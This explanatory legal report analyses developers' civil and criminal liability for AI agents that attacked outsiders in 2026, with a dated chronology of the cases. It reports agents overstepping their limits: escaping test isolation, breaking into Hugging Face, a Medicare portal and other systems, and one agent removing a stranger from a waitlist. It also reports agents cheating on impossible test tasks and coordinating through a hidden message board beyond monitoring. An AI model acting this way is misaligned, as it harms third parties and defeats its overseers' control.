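# Negligence and criminal liability of AI developers who know their systems can attack third parties

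## What must be proved to hold a developer responsible?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. During 2026, several developers, the companies that train AI models and decide how to test and release them, disclosed that agents under test had broken into outsiders' computers. The companies said nobody had told the agents to attack those outsiders. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had failed to act on signs, some of them weeks old, that its models were getting out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody is quite sure who is liable for such an attack. Most of that uncertainty is about how old rules apply to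 a new kind of accident. The rules on negligence and crime are fairly settled, and they determine what a victim or a prosecutor would have to prove.

### Civil claims and prosecutions

In a civil claim, one party, usually the injured one, asks a court to order another to pay compensation or to stop doing something. In a prosecution, the state accuses a defendant of a crime, and a conviction is punished with a fine or, for a human defendant, possibly prison. One break-in can lead to both, with different outcomes, because a prosecutor must meet a much higher standard of proof than a civil claimant.

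American law has three standards of proof. Under the ordinary civil standard, a claim must be "more probably true than not true", according to the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in California and other western states. English civil courts apply the same test, called the "balance of probabilities", as Haynes Boone's *On the 13th day of Christmas my true love gave to me* notes. Certain civil issues need clear and convincing evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves the jury with a firm belief that the contention is highly probable. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 103. Reasonable Doubt* (2023), the state's model instruction, requires an "abiding conviction that the charge is true" but does not require the evidence to remove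 every imaginary doubt.

Suppose a warning about escaping agents reached a director's inbox, but the director denies opening it. A juror who thinks it 60 percent likely that the director read the warning should accept that as a fact in an ordinary claim for compensation, but not where the law requires clear and convincing evidence. The juror must acquit if a criminal charge depends on the director having read it. Courts don't define the two higher standards as percentages, but 60 percent is too low for either.

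California's courts have described the middle standard of proof inconsistently. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 201. Highly Probable* (2025) record that the court in the *Butte Fire Cases* (2018) wanted evidence "so clear as to leave no substantial doubt". In *Nevarrez* (2013), an appeal court had declined to add those words to the jury instruction because they came too close to the criminal standard. The instruction given to jurors says only "highly probable". The same notes quote a ruling that even severe civil sanctions can rest on the ordinary standard unless especially important individual interests, such as parental rights, are at stake. In a case against a developer, the higher standard therefore applies mainly to punitive damages, which a court orders on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

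### Negligence, and who decides it

The usual civil claim for an accident is negligence. The claimant has to establish four elements:

- Duty: the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a class of people that includes the claimant.
- Breach: the defendant failed to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken.
- Causation: the breach was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
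- Damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates.

The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury decides the rest. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) therefore asks jurors only whether the defendant was negligent, whether the claimant suffered harm and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in it. The judge also sets the standard of care, which in most cases is no more precise than the conduct of a reasonably prudent person in similar circumstances. Jurors then apply it to the facts, unless the facts are so plain that reasonable minds could not differ. In England a judge sitting alone decides nearly all negligence claims, so the division between judge and jury matters less there.

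In California, the judge and the jury both consider foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind, but at different levels of generality. *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a California Supreme Court decision, confines the judge to the general category of conduct. In a case about an AI test, the judge would ask something like whether running agents with hacking skills is likely enough to lead to a break-in at an unrelated company that the law should require care. The jury would ask whether this developer, given the reports it had that day, should have foreseen harm and stopped the run. The *Cabral* court reasoned that judges who examined the particular warnings when ruling on duty would be deciding the jury's question.

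Damage can be hard to establish because a company that suffers a break-in may lose staff time, customers and money without any injury to a person or to physical property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that a gas company had no duty in negligence to guard against purely economic losses. Because the rule limits duty, a judge could apply it before a jury hears any evidence of what the developer knew.

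Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, describe several forms that might apply to AI companies: liability for defective products, liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and an employer's liability for the wrongs of its employees, which courts could perhaps extend to AI agents. If one of these applied, a victim would have much less need to show what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that legal scholars have mostly preferred such alternatives to negligence, but he defends negligence, with reservations. He argues that its flexibility suits systems that do many different things, and that it takes better account of the benefits that risky work brings to outsiders.

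Ramakrishnan also proposes that a claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. This would help a hacked company that cannot see inside the developer's testing programme. Until courts adopt this proposal, the claimant has to find evidence of carelessness.

### States of mind in criminal law

Crimes usually require a particular state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, reduces the many older terms to four. In one sentence each, and leaving the finer tests aside:

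- Negligence: the person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and was not.
- Recklessness: the person was aware of such a risk and took it anyway.
- Knowledge: the person was aware of the relevant facts, or was practically certain that the result would follow.
- Purpose: the person wanted to do the act or to cause the result.

Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, ranks hurting someone on purpose as worse than hurting them recklessly or negligently. Proof of a more serious state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one. If a criminal law that follows the Model Penal Code doesn't specify a state of mind, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

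Criminal negligence is narrower than civil negligence. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would observe, so a developer could owe a victim compensation for an ordinary lapse without having committed a crime. The Code also applies the state of mind requirement to each material element of the offence, which makes prosecution harder when a test goes wrong. An engineer who tells an agent to attack an invented company wants an attack, but may not want or even expect one on a real company that never consented. If an offence requires purpose or knowledge about the victim's lack of consent, the instruction to attack would not be enough on its own.

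### Three kinds of attack

The strength of a case depends on who set the agent to work and what that person asked for.

A test-time attack is an attack on an outsider by the developer's own agents during training or testing. For example, Google confirmed in September 2026 that three breaches had occurred the previous May. *Google agents attack outside companies* (Gibson, 2026), citing the BBC, says the model was assigned to attack a fictional company during a test but attacked real companies.

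In directed misuse, a user deliberately uses a released model to attack a victim. Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, describes one such case.

An uninstructed attack is one that a released agent carries out without its user asking for it. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes how an Australian user, fourth on the waitlist for a class, asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent removed the stranger in first place to test whether the booking system would allow it, then reported that it could not put the person back. The harm was tiny, but the case is useful because it is not clear-cut. The user did want to get ahead of other people, though he had not asked for anyone's removal. The agent also ran on a separate platform that used Anthropic's Claude, so a court would have to separate the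 developer's part from the platform's before considering the user's.

The developer's position is weakest when an attack happens during testing, chiefly because there is nobody else to blame. The developer chose the task, built the test environment, set the safeguards and could have stopped the run. In *Unprecedented*, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's models were working with reduced guardrails when they attacked Hugging Face, because the company thought the environment was isolated. Hannes Cools, a social scientist O'Brien interviewed, objected to talk of an AI acting on its own: "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." OpenAI's instructions had also called for complex attacks, so the models chose the victim but did not come up with the idea of attacking.

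Directed misuse looks different because a criminal stands between the developer and the victim. In California, a defendant generally owes no duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Weil and colleagues expect users to be liable for misuse, and developers and providers to be liable when an agent pursues goals that conflict with its user's. They add that victims will seek compensation from the developer even where the user is plainly at fault, because a user who does great damage may have no money to pay for it.

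If an agent attacks a third party during testing, its developer can argue that the risk was justifiable. Companies test an agent's ability to hack partly to learn how dangerous it is before they release it, and testing it in a supposedly sealed environment is more cautious than releasing it. This argument is stronger if the developer had no reason to doubt that the environment was sealed than if its staff had already seen agents escape it.

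### What notice can change

Notice is information that makes a developer aware of a risk, or would make a reasonable developer aware of it. It can have a limited effect on whether there is a duty. Judges decide duty for a category of conduct, so public knowledge that agents under test have attacked outsiders should count for more at this stage than a company's internal email. Foreseeability is also only one of the factors California judges weigh before making an exception to the general duty of care. Others include the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community and the availability of insurance.

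The internal email matters most for proving breach. What a reasonable person would do depends on the circumstances, including what the person has learned. A developer that has never seen an agent leave its test environment might reasonably rely on routine monitoring. Once it has seen one leave, a jury could expect it to do more, perhaps to pause the tests until it understands the cause.

Notice also bears on blame, because a person who knows of a risk and carries on may be reckless rather than merely careless. It can open the way to punitive damages, though it does not raise ordinary compensation, which depends on the size of the loss, not the seriousness of the lapse. California's *Civil Code section 3294* allows punitive damages on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety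 of others". If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or ratified the wrong, or have knowingly kept on an unfit employee in conscious disregard of others. A warning that reached only a junior engineer might therefore help to prove negligence without supporting punitive damages.

This gives developers a reason not to investigate what their systems can do. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of liability law, because society relies heavily on developers to discover those capabilities, and he concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. Negligence law partly addresses the problem, because a developer that should have investigated can be liable for failing to. But recklessness and punitive damages for conscious disregard depend on what somebody in the company was actually aware of, so ignorance still helps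 the defence.

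## What did developers know before their AI agents attacked outsiders?

The best-documented test-time attack is the one on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. Two accounts came out on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a dated history from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of their messages to each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

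The independent investigators could check little about what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Evidence of the earlier warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admissions are more credible because they are against its interest, but its statements about what senior people failed to realise are less reliable, since they help its defence and the investigators did not examine them.

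### Warnings from April to June

OpenAI meant to keep its test environments cut off from the internet, but agents could still download software from an internal library that many tests shared. OpenAI later found that agents had been leaving their own files there since at least 20 April.

On 8 May OpenAI accidentally set an agent a training task that it could not complete without the internet. The agent tried and failed to get out through the library. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note in the library asking other agents for a copy. From 13 May agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, so the library became an improvised message board. OpenAI's systems kept traces of all this, but the company does not report that anyone noticed at the time.

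Agents first reached the open internet through the library on 26 May. The same day, agents in an unrelated run, where OpenAI allowed restricted browsing, used other people's Hugging Face accounts to set up projects on the site. OpenAI has found no link between those projects and the July attack. It writes that "around the same time" an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access.

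That is the earliest OpenAI says its people noticed agents getting out, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told, what, if anything, was done in response, or whether the team saw agents using outsiders' accounts. The last omission matters because a developer that has watched agents use outsiders' accounts knows more about the danger to third parties than one that has seen only a leak in its own test environment.

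On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator control of the library. They used it until 4 July. A security monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the library as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

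This is the most damaging entry in OpenAI's chronology, because the people whose job was to judge such alerts had identified the source and let the activity continue. But their knowledge was limited. OpenAI describes the activity they traced as internal, does not say they knew agents had reached the internet, and dates the discovery of the administrator-level takeover to 5 July.

METR, an outside organisation, had given a more general warning. Between March and June it published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their strongest internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge. OpenAI had taken part, so it could hardly claim to be unaware that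 agents might escape supervision. But the finding did not concern a particular test, and it would not have helped the on-call staff decide what to do on 27 June.

### The pause and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the library and it stopped working. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken it over. OpenAI took the library offline and revoked the agents' access. It told Wijk and colleagues that it also paused a number of evaluations over the next few days. On 6 July it brought a rebuilt library online, with the known route to administrator control closed, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

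OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at this time about the message board or the significance of agents communicating with one another. Its responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the shutdown. If both statements are true, either the information did not reach the people with the authority to keep the tests closed, or they did not understand it.

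OpenAI found and repaired a flaw before the restart, so it can fairly say that it did not simply restart a system it knew to be broken. But the repair dealt only with the route the agents had used, not with their tendency to look for routes, which had appeared in the records since 8 May. Researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets big enough to run for days. The first of the new runs that the investigators examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just over three hours later.

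The test's design encouraged this. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May also had a task it could not complete by permitted means. OpenAI presents this pattern as a finding of its investigation after the attack, not as something staff understood when they restarted the tests.

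### The attack and the published figures

The July attacks affected other outsiders before Hugging Face. On 9 July agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and began using somebody else's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. On 10 July they obtained working logins for Hugging Face users. They extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's own systems early on 11 July and were running commands there by that afternoon. By 13 July they had copied four private collections of source code and taken credentials for several internal services. OpenAI's description of these days mentions no warning reaching its staff.

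The published figures for the size of the attack seem inconsistent mainly because they count different things. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These are estimates by Wijk and colleagues, who warn that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and that those agents made mistakes.

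The figure of 17,000 comes from Hugging Face, the victim. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and The Decoder later put the total at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about 25 actions per attacking agent, so the action and agent counts are compatible.

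Two and a half days also fits OpenAI's dates for the break-in itself, 11 to 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days, probably counting from 8 July, when agents set up the new message board, to 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. If so, the first days were preparation, and much of the activity was aimed at cheating on the test rather than at Hugging Face.

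### The safeguards left off

OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses for the models it sells: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional review in which another model checks risky actions before they go ahead. It says it wanted to measure the most its models could do so that it could design suitable protection before release. Filters would have prevented that measurement by flagging the test's own tasks as unsafe.

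After the attack, OpenAI repeated the tests, this time with the instructions and setup that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model, also absent from the original tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried.

OpenAI's reason explains the lack of monitoring less well, because an alarm that only watches an agent need not lower its score. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but it had concentrated on agents doing coding work inside the company, not on research tests. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents' reasoning did contain evidence of what was happening. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent's reasoning on discovering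 the message board ("We've found other agents!") and report that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning showed they recognised it as out of scope.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

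On 19 July, an alert that agents were attacking OpenAI's own network led OpenAI to the answer. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

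The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report gives more credit to the company's own alert and says Hugging Face supplied the confirmation. But in both accounts, nobody at OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in until days after it was over. If "loss of control" includes agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI first became aware of it in late May, according to its own report.

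The two sides disagree more about what the earlier warnings meant. OpenAI admits the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the restart, and concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, broke its own internal policies and made an attack "entirely foreseeable".

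OpenAI does not concede any of those three points in its report. The complaint is also less definite about what OpenAI knew than its tone suggests. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources. Only "ignored" implies that somebody saw the signs, since a company can miss them through carelessness alone.

### Anthropic's three intrusions

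Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, that it did not know of any problem until it went looking. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, it began on 23 July to review 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified six runs in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations; the earliest of these runs was in April. It sent notices to all three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

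The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online, which Anthropic says neither company knew. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and went on to attack real ones.

The three models involved behaved differently as evidence grew that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Early in that run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. An internal research model broke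 into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

By Anthropic's account, none of its employees had an alert to act on, so its records contain no decision comparable to OpenAI's of 27 June. But for about three months the company held transcripts showing its model attacking a real organisation and did not review them closely enough to notice. It accepts that checking the internet connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely. It had also switched off the filters and monitoring it applies to released models, for the same reason as OpenAI, although the models kept their safety training.

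Anthropic says that OpenAI's models broke out of isolation, while Claude used access that people had left open. The company has an obvious interest in that contrast, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published the post. It later halted AI training temporarily and tightened its security, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

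Meta disclosed a similar incident within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, according to Aptible's blog post *Agentic AI security*, which traces the incident to the same outside testing firm. The post is weak evidence of what Meta knew.

### Later disclosures

An intrusion in Australia happened before the Hugging Face attack but came to light after it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing old runs.

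On 10 September, OpenAI reported the breach to the agency responsible for the portal by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government announced the breach on 24 September and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

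The Medicare agent was doing a research task, not a hacking test, so its behaviour suggests a wider danger than the one OpenAI's responders were dealing with in early July. But if OpenAI discovered the incident only in its later review, the incident isn't evidence of what the responders knew at the time. The four weeks between documenting the breach and emailing the agency raise the separate problem of how quickly a developer warns a victim once it knows about a breach.

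Even less is public about OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it found out about the episode or how much it knew, Fortune (2026) reported. The company called the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. Google's three breaches of May 2026 also became public only in September.

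The largest figure comes from California's lawsuit, in which the Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes these as escapes from containment, which is narrower than the complaint's wording. Neither description means that the agents attacked outsiders 80 times.

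The count has no dates, so it also can't show how many of these incidents OpenAI knew about before 11 July. OpenAI may have discovered many of them later, as it did the Medicare intrusion. The state alleges that the company has refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents" it knows about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this complaint. Until those details emerge, the record of April to July is the strongest evidence of what OpenAI knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

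### The incidents compared

| Incident | What the developer knew beforehand | Who knew | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Agents had reached the internet without permission (seen about 26 May), used a shared library as a message board (27 June) and taken it over (5 July) | An internal team, on-call staff and incident responders; OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board | Let the run continue on 27 June; shut the library on 5 July; resumed hacking tests on 7 July; began stopping them on 19 July |
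| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | Nothing, according to Anthropic, although its transcripts recorded the attacks | Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular, according to Anthropic | Reviewed old runs and stopped all hacking tests on 23 July; notified the victims on 27 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Australian Medicare portal, 19 June 2026 | Other agents had reached the internet without permission (seen about 26 May) | An internal team | Documented the intrusion by 12 August; emailed the agency on 10 September |
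| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | OpenAI did not say | OpenAI did not say | Called it similar to incidents already disclosed |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, as alleged by California | Unclear, because the complaint's count has no dates | Unclear | Gave the count to the Attorney General, who alleges that it withheld the details |

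## Does a developer owe a duty of care to strangers?

The victim of a test-time attack usually has no contract with the developer that covers the test. In American negligence law, whether someone owes a duty of care to a stranger generally depends on who created the risk. Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care. Physical harm includes bodily injury and damage to land or tangible belongings. Under section 37, someone who did not create a risk usually has no duty to protect others from it.

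California has a similar rule in Civil Code section 1714(a), which makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The California Supreme Court explained in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023) that this duty applies only if the defendant created the risk, which includes making the claimant's position worse.

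### Who created the risk?

A test-time attack falls squarely under the general duty, because the developer sets up and runs the test.

In an uninstructed attack, a user set the agent to work but did not ask for any harm. *Kuciemba* suggests that the user's role doesn't remove the developer's duty to the victim. In that case, a worker allegedly caught COVID-19 on a building site and infected his wife. He was the immediate cause of her illness, but the court asked whether the employer's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". A developer that trains an agent and puts it on the market has likewise contributed to the risk, even though the user set the agent to work.

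Directed misuse is the hardest case to classify. A defendant usually isn't liable for a third party's conduct. California's courts started from that rule in a case against a university after one student stabbed another, and in a case against a sports body after a coach abused athletes. But neither organisation had contributed to the danger, and the rule doesn't protect a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. In *Weirum* (1975), the California Supreme Court held that a radio station owed a duty to a driver killed by listeners taking part in its contest. A hacked company would argue that the developer, like the radio station, increased the risk, because the developer supplied the means of attack. The developer would reply that it sold a general tool and that a criminal chose what to do with it.

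### Knowledge and special relationships

A special relationship can create a duty even if somebody else created the danger. The leading example is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him. The psychologist's superior then told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months after the threat.

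The court held that therapists who conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Knowing about the threat was not enough to create a duty. The campus police had also heard about it, but the court allowed no claim against them because the parents had not shown a relationship between the police and Poddar that would create one.

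A victim of directed misuse would therefore have to argue that a developer's relationship with its user resembles a therapist's with a patient. This argument has some merit if the model runs on the developer's own servers, where staff can see suspicious requests and close accounts. But Poddar's therapist knew whom Poddar was threatening, while a developer may know only that a user seems to be planning an attack on somebody.

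The victim of a test-time attack doesn't need a special relationship with the developer, because the developer created the risk. *Tarasoff* is still useful for its treatment of prediction. Professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The judges replied that they expected only the skill and care normal in the profession, and that inaccurate prediction could not cancel the duty. A developer who argues that nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do should expect a similar answer. The judgment also gives developers some protection, because it held that a therapist's mistake, seen in hindsight, does not prove negligence.

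### Foreseeable harm without a duty

A court can decide that defendants who create a foreseeable risk owe no duty if it thinks liability would do too much damage. In *Kuciemba*, Robert Kuciemba and his wife Corby alleged that his employer, Victory Woodworks, had broken a San Francisco health order by moving workers to his site when it had reason to believe they had been exposed to COVID-19. The California Supreme Court accepted that infection of workers' families was foreseeable and found that moral blame also favoured a duty, but it still refused to recognise one.

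The court was mainly concerned about the number of possible claims. Every employer in California could have become a defendant, and millions of people could have sued. Even perfect precautions could not have eliminated the risk, and fear of lawsuits might have led essential businesses to slow down or close.

The same court had reached the opposite conclusion and found a duty in *Kesner* (2016), where workers carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes and relatives developed a rare cancer. Relatively few companies used asbestos, and the court could keep the number of claimants manageable by limiting the duty to members of the worker's household. Whether a developer owes a duty depends largely on which of these two cases its own more closely resembles.

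### The Rowland factors in a test-time attack

California judges start from the general duty of care and weigh seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to decide whether policy clearly justifies an exception for a whole category of cases. The category here is the testing of agents with hacking skills. The following analysis assumes that the victim has suffered physical harm, since financial loss raises a separate problem.

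Foreseeability of harm is the most important factor. Judges assess it using the information available at the time, so a victim of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have a harder case than a victim of an attack after that year's disclosures. But developers already had some public warning. In both *Kesner* and *Kuciemba*, the court treated official safety rules as evidence that employers could foresee the danger. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. As Ramakrishnan notes, these include cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight. A victim could cite SB 53 as evidence that a developer could foresee an attack, though it is weaker evidence for smaller break-ins because the law addresses catastrophic risks.

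The certainty that the claimant suffered injury matters mainly when the only harm is intangible, such as emotional distress. It would not be an issue with a wrecked server, because that harm is tangible.

The connection between the developer's conduct and the injury is close, because the developer's own agents do the damage. In *Kuciemba* this factor favoured a duty only slightly, since a worker could have caught the virus on the way home or in a shop. Computer records make the source of an attack easier to trace than the source of an infection. A mistake by an outside testing firm, such as the misunderstanding behind Anthropic's three intrusions, wouldn't necessarily weaken the connection, because a third party's conduct doesn't do so if it was foreseeable.

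Moral blame is greater when defendants profit from a risk or have much more knowledge and control than the people they endanger. A commercial developer fits this description, and outsiders usually don't know that a test is running. The developer can fairly answer that it tests dangerous abilities partly to protect the public, and that some victims are sophisticated technology companies rather than the powerless claimants to whom courts have been most sympathetic.

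The policy of preventing future harm also favours a duty here, although the court in *Kuciemba* found it mixed or slightly against one. Employers can't control whether their workers wear masks at home, but a developer decides whether a test runs, what it connects to and who watches it. A serious objection is that fear of liability might lead developers to test less and release models they understand less well. But a duty of care would require them to test carefully, not to prevent every accident.

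The burden on the defendant is mainly the cost of future precautions, not the cost of compensating people for past carelessness. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the July attack suggests that useful precautions are affordable. Judges must also consider the consequences for the community. Few companies train agents this capable, so the number of defendants would be small, as with asbestos. The number of victims is harder to limit, because agents that spread across the internet could damage thousands of computers, and this gives the developer its best argument from *Kuciemba*.

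The last factor is whether insurance is available and what it costs. The court in *Kuciemba* had too little information to reach a conclusion, and a judge might well say the same about a type of accident that first became widely known in 2026.

A judge can let one factor outweigh all the others. But the reasons for refusing a duty in *Kuciemba* apply only weakly to a handful of companies that control their own tests, so a California judge would probably keep the duty for physical harm.

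### The kind of harm or the exact path?

A developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular way its agents got out. Courts have disagreed for a century about how much a defendant must be able to foresee. In *Palsgraf* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because harm to her was not reasonably foreseeable. The dissenting judge thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that foreseeability should limit liability later, when the jury considers causation.

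California judges decide duty by the category of conduct and the kind of harm, as *Cabral* requires, so the exact path of an attack is irrelevant at that stage. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites a survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, which found that most state courts instead examined the particular injury or risk. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty.

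Where the details matter, the result can depend on how a lawyer describes the event. Every developer should foresee that "an AI agent might do some damage", but nobody could foresee the date, route and victim of a particular attack. A sensible description, such as "agents instructed to hack might reach the internet and break into somebody's computers", is specific enough for a developer to decide what precautions to take. Isolating and monitoring the agents would be reasonable whichever route they found.

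The developer can raise the argument about the exact path again when the case reaches the jury. It should fail on breach, because no state court requires the precise injury to have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two equally drunk drivers, who are equally careless even though one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. But the victim must also show that the breach was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning that the two are closely enough linked for liability to be fair. A claim can fail on this point if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

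### Should developers benefit from opacity?

AI developers often can't explain why a model acted as it did, and some legal scholars conclude that its mistakes are unforeseeable. Abungu rejects this defence because he thinks developers chose the opacity. Engineers simplify a problem by deciding which features to specify and which to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers specify the performance they want and let training find a way to achieve it. They could build simpler models that people can follow, such as decision trees, but prefer complex neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more.

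In his view, developers also choose to make their systems autonomous. In reinforcement learning, they define a reward and let the model find strategies that earn it. They give up some control in exchange for ability, so it would be unfair to let them use the resulting unpredictability to defeat a victim's claim.

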